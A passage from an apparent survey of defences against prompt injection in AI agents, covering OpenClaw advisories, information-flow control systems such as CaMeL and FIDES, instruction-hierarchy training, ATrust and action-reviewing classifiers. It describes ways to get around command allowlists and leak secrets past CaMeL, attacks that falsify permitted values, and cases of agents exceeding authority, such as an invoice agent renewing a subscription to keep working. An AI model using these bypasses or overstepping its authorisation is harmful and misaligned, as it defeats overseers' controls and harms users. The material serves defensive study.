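The researchers drew a data flow diagram of OpenClaw and applied STRIDE to it. At each boundary they asked what an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood in between. They left out repudiation, and included denial of service only where the flaw was visible in the code. They identified five boundaries, which the table matches with common flaws among the 446 published security advisories they could analyse.

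| Boundary | Question for the code | Flaws (number of advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Text to prompt or memory | Is this text safe among trusted instructions? | A folder's name alters the system prompt (no separate count) |
| Argument to execution | Is this argument safe to run? | Command injection (30) |
| Action to resource | Does the action stay within its limits? | Path traversal (31); following links to files elsewhere (15) |
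| Action to outside world | Is this address or log entry safe to send? | Requests to addresses an attacker chose (20) |
| Caller to function | May this caller use this function? | Authorisation bypass (77); missing authorisation (18) |

Zhang and colleagues then wrote rules for two code scanners, using 229 advisories from before April 2026, and tested them on 217 later ones. The scanners flagged 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws with their standard rules, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the new ones. The scoring was generous because it counted a warning anywhere in a file that the eventual fix changed as a success. On OpenClaw's current code, each scanner produced about 3,500 warnings or more, and only 6 of the 50 that a reviewer inspected were correct. The rules are useful to an auditor who has time to sort through many false warnings.

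*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories by component. The gateway, which connects and authenticates the other parts, had 121, the code that receives messages from chat services had 119, and the policy for shell commands had 77. Only 11 concerned the model's context. These counts show how much can go wrong in the code that this view relies on, but they are weak evidence of how common prompt injection is, because an advisory usually describes a fault that a programmer can fix.

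OpenClaw's command policy, for example, read the text of a command to work out which program would run, then looked for that program on an allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues describe several ways to defeat this check. An attacker can split a command across lines, abbreviate an option so that the filter doesn't recognise it, or use BusyBox, a single program that contains many others. A monitor that accepts only named actions with typed arguments avoids this problem because it has no shell text to interpret.

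### Payments of the same form

The main objection to this view is that a legitimate payment and a fraudulent one can look identical, even to a monitor without bugs. Suppose the real printing firm bills for a job it never did, at the contract price. The supplier, the account and the amount all pass the monitor's checks. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

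*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports attacks that got past a monitor in this way. With the monitor in place, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against a small Qwen model and 12 of 156 against a larger one. All the successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent falsified the content of an action that the policy allowed. The monitor limited which attacks could succeed, but their success rate depended on how readily the model complied. Both models are small and old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but a better model behind the same monitor would still be open to this kind of attack.

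One reply is to give the monitor more facts. *ConfGuard* (2026) protects agents that plan machinery maintenance. It compares the values in a tool call with a calibrated physical model of the machine and rejects any that are inconsistent, even from a permitted source. The invoice agent's equivalent is a delivery record. If the warehouse never received the printing, code can hold the invoice without judging anybody's intentions. This doesn't help with a consultant who bills for forty hours when nobody recorded the time.

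Another reply is to fix the policy before the agent reads anything from outside. In *Trident* (2026), a separate model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, a root policy and the tool definitions, and ordinary code enforces them. If a clerk asks the agent to pay the printer's March invoice, the rules can permit one payment to the printer, and nothing in the invoice can add a second. The user may have to review legitimate steps that the rules don't cover. This design also trusts a model to understand the request, although outside text can't reach that model. If the model omits a rule, the code can't enforce it.

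The company can also limit its losses from a perfect imitation. If code caps payments to the printer at £3,000 a month, the company can't lose more than that to false printer invoices in any month. It can also require a person to approve new commitments, such as the subscription, but this helps only if that person can check something the code couldn't.

These replies leave some cases unsolved, often including the amount on an invoice. That amount has to come from the supplier, and code can check it only against the company's own records. If nobody recorded what the company ordered or received, a stricter monitor won't help, and a clerk processing the invoice by hand would have the same problem.

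## The view that trust follows where the data came from

Another view holds that an output is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy data that shaped it, so designers should draw boundaries around data as well as around components. A model's output may contain both an amount from a supplier's invoice and an account number from the company's own records, and a rule that treats the whole output as untrusted makes no distinction between the two.

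The main technique is information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a provenance label, software works out the label of anything derived from it, and a policy engine checks the labels before a tool runs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted the technique to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), and the rules below come from that paper.

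### Labels for a payment and an email

A label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the second part is the set of people permitted to read the data. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the worse integrity of the two, and only people who may read both may read the result:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂), where T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". A model's output gets the combined label of its whole context because it is hard to establish which parts of the context the model used.

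The policy engine then applies two conditions. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data (Q ⊆ R, where Q is the set of recipients and R the set of permitted readers).

For the invoice agent, let F stand for the finance staff, P for the printing firm and C for a competing printer.

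| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The printer's email | U | {F, P} |
| The printer's supplier record | T | {F, P} |
| Prices in the printer's contract | T | {F, P} |
| Prices in the competitor's contract | T | {F, C} |

Suppose one model reads the printer's email and supplier record, then requests a payment. The request's label is (U, {F, P}) ⊔ (T, {F, P}) = (U, {F, P}), which is untrusted, so the policy engine blocks the request. This stops the fraud with the new bank details, however convincing the email is. It also stops every legitimate payment, because each run of this agent starts with an outsider's email.

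Under the strict rule, the account number is untrusted even if code looks it up in the trusted supplier records, because the code finds the record using a supplier number from the email. The company therefore has to allow an exception called endorsement, which relabels data as trusted after a check or a decision by someone with authority. It could let ordinary code decide when to request a payment, endorse any account number from the supplier records, and endorse any amount that matches the contract. An outsider could then influence which supplier gets paid but couldn't introduce a new account.

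With email, the label's set of permitted readers matters more. Suppose the printer asks why its invoice is on hold, and the model drafts a reply after reading the printer's contract. The reply's label is (U, {F, P}), and the second condition allows it because P is in the set. If the model has also read the competitor's contract, the label becomes (U, {F, P} ∩ {F, C}) = (U, {F}), and the reply may not go to the printer. This applies even if the reply doesn't mention the competitor, since the competitor's contract may have influenced the wording.

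A team can require both conditions or only one. Costa and colleagues allow an email if it meets either condition, so a user can deliberately send a secret to an outsider as long as no untrusted text has influenced the decision.

### The dual-model pattern

If one model reads everything, its context soon becomes untrusted and stays that way. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

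If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2, which the privileged model then has the controller display. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so instructions in the email cannot reach it. As the one exception, Willison lets the privileged model see an answer, such as a category, once the controller has checked that it is on a fixed list.

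Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also persuade a user to paste malicious text into a request.

### CaMeL

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues described a more basic flaw in a paper from Google DeepMind, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without having read the notes. As in the invoice fraud, the attacker changes a value used in the plan without changing the plan itself.

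Their system, CaMeL, tracks the values as well. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calling tools and using a quarantined model to extract values from text.
3. For each value, the interpreter records which other values it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
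4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, it may send an email only if the recipient's address is trusted, and otherwise asks the user.

The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any, so the tool's description must fully specify their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to systems with several agents, calls this a modest, one-time job.

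Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Combining the tasks with injected instructions gives 629 attack cases. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all 629. None of the attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own defence. Because a competitor adapted CaMeL for this test, the results may understate its performance.

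Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of CaMeL's policies from that of its two-model structure. They ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times with the policy checks and three times without them. GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them, and a second model, MiMo-v2.5, completed 34 and 18. Across both models, the attack succeeded in 5 of 622 completed attack runs without the checks and in none of 588 with them.

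On these figures, the policies halved the number of completed tasks to stop the last 1% of attacks. The benchmark understates their value because it mostly tests attacks that the structure can stop without them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the user's task would never include, so writing the plan first is generally enough. Only a policy can stop an attacker who changes the account number in a payment the user requested, because that attack needs no extra call.

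Even the structure failed twice, when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could use any of the tools to carry out whatever instructions were in the file, so the attacker could again choose the agent's actions.

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that outside text can't add steps to the program, and that no value reaches a tool unless its tags satisfy the policy. This guarantee has no formal proof, and Garby and colleagues found leaks. For example, a program can set a variable to "yes", then change it to "no" if a customer's balance is at or below some threshold. When the balance is above the threshold, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret. A later line can then send an email if the variable is still "yes", which reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL also retries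 failed programs from a loop outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks tags. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter and gave a machine-checked proof that public results can't depend on secrets except through whether the program finishes. Likewise, trusted results can't depend on untrusted data except in that same way, unless the program explicitly endorses the data. Their agent, Randori, debugs its program on made-up tool results before running it on real ones, so it doesn't need a retry loop that could leak information.

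### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model never reads a tool result, so it can't change its plan when the agent finds something unexpected. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible. Its planner works in the ordinary agent loop and reads trusted results directly. The orchestrator puts a value in a variable only if reading it would make the context less trusted. The planner may open the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and it loses access to tools that require trust.

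The planner can also ask a quarantined model a narrow question. In one example, a user wants a hotel booked if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and returns only "true" or "false". One bit can't carry an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the planner read it and make the booking, though a fake review could still change the answer.

The table shows results for GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The first four columns show the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack. The last shows the number of successful attacks, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged or that the researchers' policies allowed.

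| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Policy checks stop the attacks with either agent, and hiding untrusted values lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Travel is the exception because most of its tasks use tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent loses no tasks to the checks and FIDES only makes the tasks harder. FIDES completes more tasks with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1 and policy checks, it completed 64.5% of the office tasks, 68.0% in travel, 56.2% in banking and 54.3% in Slack.

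Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. If the agent performs the same sequence of tool calls on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider may see must be the same. The property doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the choice of calls. If the agent replies to the printer only when money is left in the quarterly budget, the printer can infer from a reply that money is left. Preventing such inferences too would in effect ban the agent from taking publicly visible actions after reading any secret. FIDES also assumes that the user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

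### Six design patterns

A company may not need a general-purpose agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask what a more limited agent can do safely. In their view, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

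| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Make a request that selects a listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data. | Change what the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and code or another model combines the answers. | Falsify the answer about their own document |
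| Dual model | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads. | Falsify the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL. | Change content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's request into, say, a database query, then deletes the request from the context. | Influence the query |

One example is an agent that searches for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In a naive design, instructions in a malicious file could make the agent send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice.

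The invoice agent with the shared mailbox does the same job on every email, so it hardly needs a planning model. Its developers can write the steps in ordinary code and have a quarantined model extract the supplier number, the invoice number and the amount. CaMeL and FIDES are more useful for an assistant whose user may ask for anything.

### Finished tasks and approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these defences reduce the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent completes by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because the benchmark lets an undefended agent act without approval, while a real product would ask a person before doing anything consequential. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes without asking anyone, assuming that an ordinary agent must ask before every consequential call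 and a labelled agent must ask only when a call fails the policy.

By this measure, labels help. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without asking the user, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies, completed 59.1%. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The comparison assumes that people refuse every malicious request, which favours the ordinary agent.

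The designs also use more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied them to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL's design added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, and FIDES's added 29.6 times, because FIDES sends the planner the full history at every step.

The published results for these designs come from benchmarks and simulations, not from products with real users. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as a promising prototype and lists gaps to close before companies deploy it, including its complete trust in the user's first prompt. Shipped agents tend to use a cruder rule based on the type of tool, regardless of where the data came from. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, which reads without asking the user but requests approval before making other tool calls.

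### Labels that spread

A common objection to information-flow control is that labels only get stricter. Suppose the invoice agent handles a batch of emails in one session. After it reads the printer's contract and the competitor's, only the finance staff may read anything it writes, so it can't reply to either supplier. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

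Dividing the work helps because, if each email gets a new session with an empty context, no session contains both contracts. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this on a larger scale, without a language model, using random tasks of up to 20 tool calls shared among 5 to 20 agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which passed to every agent that handled the data, and the researchers counted the calls that ended up labelled sensitive.

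Labels spread less when agents could send data directly to whichever agent needed it. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of calls that became sensitive by about 5 percentage points compared with the ideal arrangement. Direct links between all agents matched the ideal, but the number of links to monitor rises from 10 for five agents to 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread. Labels still spread in the ideal arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove them.

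*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in that test. But dropping labels based on an estimate gives up the certainty that was the main reason for using them.

Saved notes bring the problem back because they connect sessions the company meant to keep apart. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels on data from one request to the next. In the invoice agent, a note based on an outsider's email would still be labelled untrusted a month later. This is inconvenient if the note was correct, but it stops a false claim from becoming trusted just because the agent saved it.

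### Instructions found in the data

People often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a file that says how to pay a bill or a to-do list. Strict separation prevents this. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES failed many banking tasks for this reason and count those failures as intended. They classify the right actions as depending on what the agent reads in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

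The loss is greater on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub, where the agent often has to follow harmless instructions from outside sources. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks. The paper's own defence uses a trained model to admit relevant outside text as the task proceeds.

The replies loosen the separation in different ways. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model keep using tools after it has read untrusted text, as long as the labels permit each call. This makes programs more flexible, but a task that the policy forbids still fails. Garby and colleagues report that their implementation completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

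Randori instead lets the planning model write endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data. Using Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsement and 30 without. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the policy blocks both this attack and the legitimate task.

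No label can settle that case, because the user gave authority to whoever wrote the file and may not have known who that was. Prudentia's request for endorsement could help if it shows who can edit the file, since the user is more likely to know whether a colleague should be setting payments than whether a sentence contains an attack.

### Who sets the labels and policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write and maintain security policies. Willison welcomes CaMeL as the first defence to offer strong guarantees without adding more AI. But he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and admits to struggling with them himself after two decades in the field.

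The policies can be simple. Costa and colleagues covered 27 AgentDojo tools with three general rules, and a company's developers could assign a rule to each tool once. Labelling the data is harder. For the benchmark, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the attacks targeted it. That is a fair way to test the mechanism, but a company has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out who can write to each field. That person may be an outsider, as with the clauses in the invoice agent's contracts.

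It can also be uncertain who is allowed to read a piece of data. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system could mark an untrusted document as trusted if a classifier finds no injected instructions. This would save work, but it would make the guarantee depend on the kind of filter that information-flow control was supposed to replace.

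### False text with a correct label

A label records where text came from, not whether it is true. In one AgentDojo attack, injected text makes a travel assistant tell the user to visit a place because it is gorgeous. The assistant takes no forbidden action and reveals no secret, so FIDES doesn't block the attack. An email could similarly make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Garby and colleagues note that four separate systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, remained vulnerable to the same kinds of attack, in which either text misleads the reader or the agent follows a document that the user told it to obey. They take this as the limit of information-flow control itself.

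False content can also misdirect an action that the plan allows. An agent operating a computer may have permission to close a cookie notice, and an attacker's page can display a fake one that leads somewhere else. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* used additional models to check the screen, but these models struggled to tell fake notices from real ones without disrupting legitimate tasks.

A policy could forbid untrusted text from affecting any tool argument or answer, but then an assistant couldn't summarise an outsider's email or quote a hotel review. Trusted data can also be wrong, for example when a clerk mistypes a price.

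Costa and colleagues point out that the misleading travel advice keeps its untrusted label, so the interface can flag it. In the invoice agent's payment queue, labels could show the clerk that the account number came from the company's records while the hours worked are only the supplier's claim. The clerk would then know to check the hours with the colleague who ordered the work.

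## The view that a model can be trusted by degrees

Much of an agent's work requires judgement that fixed rules and provenance labels cannot supply, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rely partly on models to defend their agents. They train models to resist injected instructions, measure how often the defences fail, and let agents do more on their own as the results improve.

### Mixed content and switched-off rules

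The main argument for this view is that no fixed rule can separate instructions from data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a message isn't inherently one or the other. In its example, an email is plain data in one conversation, but in another the same email is a request for project details that the system prompt forbids sharing.

Zhang and Lu give a banking example. A user with $1,810 asks an agent to keep enough for the electricity bill and send Alice the rest. The agent has to look up the bill, which is $156.90, through a form on the electricity company's website. The same page contains an attacker's instruction to enter the user's bank details on a fake site. PIGuard, a filter that removes text it classifies as malicious, hid the whole page, so the agent guessed that the bill was $100 and sent Alice $1,710 instead of $1,653.10. DRIFT, which checks actions against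 rules based on the user's request, left the page visible, and the agent gave the attacker the bank details.

Strict rules also stop protecting people who switch them off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of people using Codex inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

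Supporters add that companies already manage imperfect judgement in people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. A model's failure rate can also be measured and reduced. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that better safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser extension from 7.6% to 1.4% with the same model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent before real attackers do.

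### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, attributed many attacks to models giving a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. It proposed training a model to rank the system prompt above user messages, and user messages above tool results. The model could still follow a lower-ranked instruction that did not conflict with higher-ranked ones. In a post with the same title, Willison explained that some instructions in untrusted text are harmless and that refusing them all may make a product worse. The Decoder reports that this first version used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

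OpenAI has since added a level for developers, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the current rule with sets. B₀ contains every response the model could give, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

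Suppose the invoice agent's developer tells it to reply only to addresses on record, and a clerk tells it to reply in French. The model can follow both instructions. If an email then asks for the reply to go to a new address, that request conflicts with the developer's instruction, so the model should ignore it. But if the email asks for the contract prices and nobody has forbidden sharing them, the rule, read literally, lets the model comply, so the developer still has to anticipate what outsiders might ask for.

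Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing valid JSON (a data format). An attacker model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward whenever it still followed the higher-priority instruction. This training raised its average score on 16 tests of the instruction hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%, although paid human attackers still succeeded in 11.7% of their assignments.

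The training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats from 71% to 66%. Some of the training tasks penalise needless refusals, for instance when the model has a password that it has been told isn't confidential. Trained without those tasks, the model resisted slightly more attacks, but its helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The hierarchy also depends on ordinary code to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that training gives text more influence once it carries a privileged label. If the orchestrator pasted a supplier's email into the clerk's message, that training would make the model more likely to obey the supplier.

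Organisations may need more levels of trust than models have learned. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five levels and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels in training, which already gives ten pairs that can conflict.

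*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often violate the instruction hierarchy they have learned. Its method strengthens the privileged parts of a prompt, without retraining, by changing the numbers the model stores for each part. In tests where instructions directly conflicted, the method raised compliance with the higher-priority instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%. A company that rents its model can't normally make such changes.

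### Marking and filtering outside text

Developers can also mark untrusted text so that the model is less likely to obey it. One technique, called spotlighting, puts delimiters around the text, inserts a marker between its words, or changes every token in it. Google uses spotlighting in Chrome's agent, as Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A simpler technique repeats the user's request after each tool result. In Zhang and Lu's tests with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, repetition cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.7% to 35.8%. When there was no attack, it raised the share of tasks completed from 70.9% to 88.8%.

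Classifiers look for attacks directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scans tool results and adds a warning to the context if one looks like an injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the warning tells the agent to return to the user's request. Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees and blocks any action based on content it judges to be an attack.

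OpenAI is sceptical of relying on such filters. It says the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other, and that recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often when the filter lacks the necessary context. The fraudster's email about new bank details is an attack of this kind.

### ATrust

Zhang and Lu's defence, ATrust (November 2026), asks whether outside text is relevant to the task and doesn't try to judge whether it is malicious. Relevance changes as a task proceeds. A bank's verification code means nothing when the user first asks for a transfer, but the agent needs it a few steps later. ATrust therefore builds up a set of trusted information, written Eₜ after step t:

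1. At the start, the set contains only the user's request, so E₀ = q.
2. When a tool returns text, a small admission model splits it into segments. It tags each segment as related or unrelated to the task, using the tool call and everything in Eₜ₋₁.
3. ATrust condenses the related segments and adds them to the set, giving Eₜ.
4. The agent chooses its next action using Eₜ and its record of the task so far.

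In the electricity example, the agent kept the form and the bill, dropped the attacker's instruction, and sent Alice the right amount. ATrust also drops harmless text, such as unrelated emails, which gives the agent less to read.

The admission model is a version of Qwen3.5-4B that Zhang and Lu trained on 1,030 examples. The table shows their results with GPT-4o as the agent. It includes AuthGraph, an earlier defence that compares the source of a call's inputs with what the user authorised. All figures are percentages, and completed tasks are those the agent finished under attack.

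| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 46.7 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Repeating the request | 72.3 | 35.8 | 56.1 | 31.2 |
| PIGuard | 18.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | 33.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AuthGraph | 58.0 | 1.0 | 47.0 | 2.0 |
| ATrust | 66.8 | 1.2 | 61.1 | 4.4 |

ATrust completed the most tasks on AgentDyn, where outside text often contains instructions that the agent needs, but it let through more attacks than the stricter defences. With Kimi-K2.5, the newest agent model in the study, it cut successful attacks on AgentDyn from 11.7% to 1.3% and raised completed tasks from 54.2% to 70.5%. On AgentDojo it cut successful attacks from 8.3% to 0.5%, but completed tasks fell from 82.4% to 77.1%.

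Two further tests on AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, suggest why the method works. When Zhang and Lu fixed the trusted set at the user's request, successful attacks rose from 3.6% to 14.0%. When they replaced the admission model with Qwen3-Coder, which is about a hundred times larger but was not trained for the task, the rate rose to 35.1%. Adding a sentence that declared all sources trustworthy also helped attackers, but far fewer attacks succeeded than with no defence.

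The weakness of this approach is that text can be relevant to a task without coming from someone with authority over it. The benchmark's example attack, a demand to log in to another site, has little to do with the user's task. In the invoice fraud, however, the new account number is highly relevant to paying the printer, so ATrust would probably admit it. The number would then count as trusted information when the admission model evaluated the next piece of text. A provenance label would still show that the number came from an outsider.

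### Models that review actions

A second model can check what the agent is about to do. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and a classifier reviews riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they can contain injected text, and removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could sway the decision.

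The check has two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs towards blocking, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

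Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since fallen from 12% to 7% after changes that mostly gave the classifier more information about the user's environment.

Chrome's reviewer, the User Alignment Critic, likewise receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. It rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google now describes it as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

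Anthropic acknowledges that this isolation has a drawback. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. A reviewer of this kind would have the same problem checking the invoice agent's payments, since it couldn't determine whether an account number came from the supplier record or a fraudster's email.

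### Permissions that grow with evidence

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation starts an agent with little access and widens it in phases. Continuous evaluation should inform each change, including reductions in access after a failure. Anthropic did something similar with auto mode. After months of testing, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, but left it optional for Enterprise customers at first. In October it announced the same change for most of its apps.

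The amount of evidence a team needs depends on how much failure it can tolerate. A standard statistical rule is that if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose the invoice agent handles 3,000 invoices in six weeks without an error. Its error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 24 wrong payments a year. Showing that it makes fewer than one wrong payment a year would take 72,000 payments without an error, or three years.

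Widening a model's permissions therefore works best where mistakes do little harm and happen often enough to be counted. A clean record is also weak evidence of how the model will behave under attack, or of how the next model will behave.

### An extra layer or the only one

The main objection is that a filter that works most of the time doesn't enforce a boundary, because an attacker can keep trying. Supporters largely concede this. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect reviewing agents to ever provide "deterministic guarantees", and write that their own agent "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

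They can reply that a filter that stops 99% of attacks leaves only about 1 in 100 to test the boundaries that code does enforce. If that code has an undiscovered flaw, like the Teams service on Copilot's allowlist, fewer attacks can exploit it. Fewer alarms also leave staff more time to investigate each one. ChatGPT, for example, uses both kinds of defence. OpenAI says its safety training defeats most of the attempts it knows of to steal information from conversations. For the rest, a check called Safe Url looks for outgoing requests that would reveal such information, then blocks them or asks the user.

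This reply assumes an enforced boundary behind the filter. The three companies' products differ in how much they enforce with ordinary code.

| Product | What a model decides | What ordinary code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Whether risky commands and web requests may run | The user's permission rules, and a return to manual approval after repeated blocks |
| Codex with Auto-review | Whether an action may leave the sandbox | Limits on files and network access inside the sandbox |
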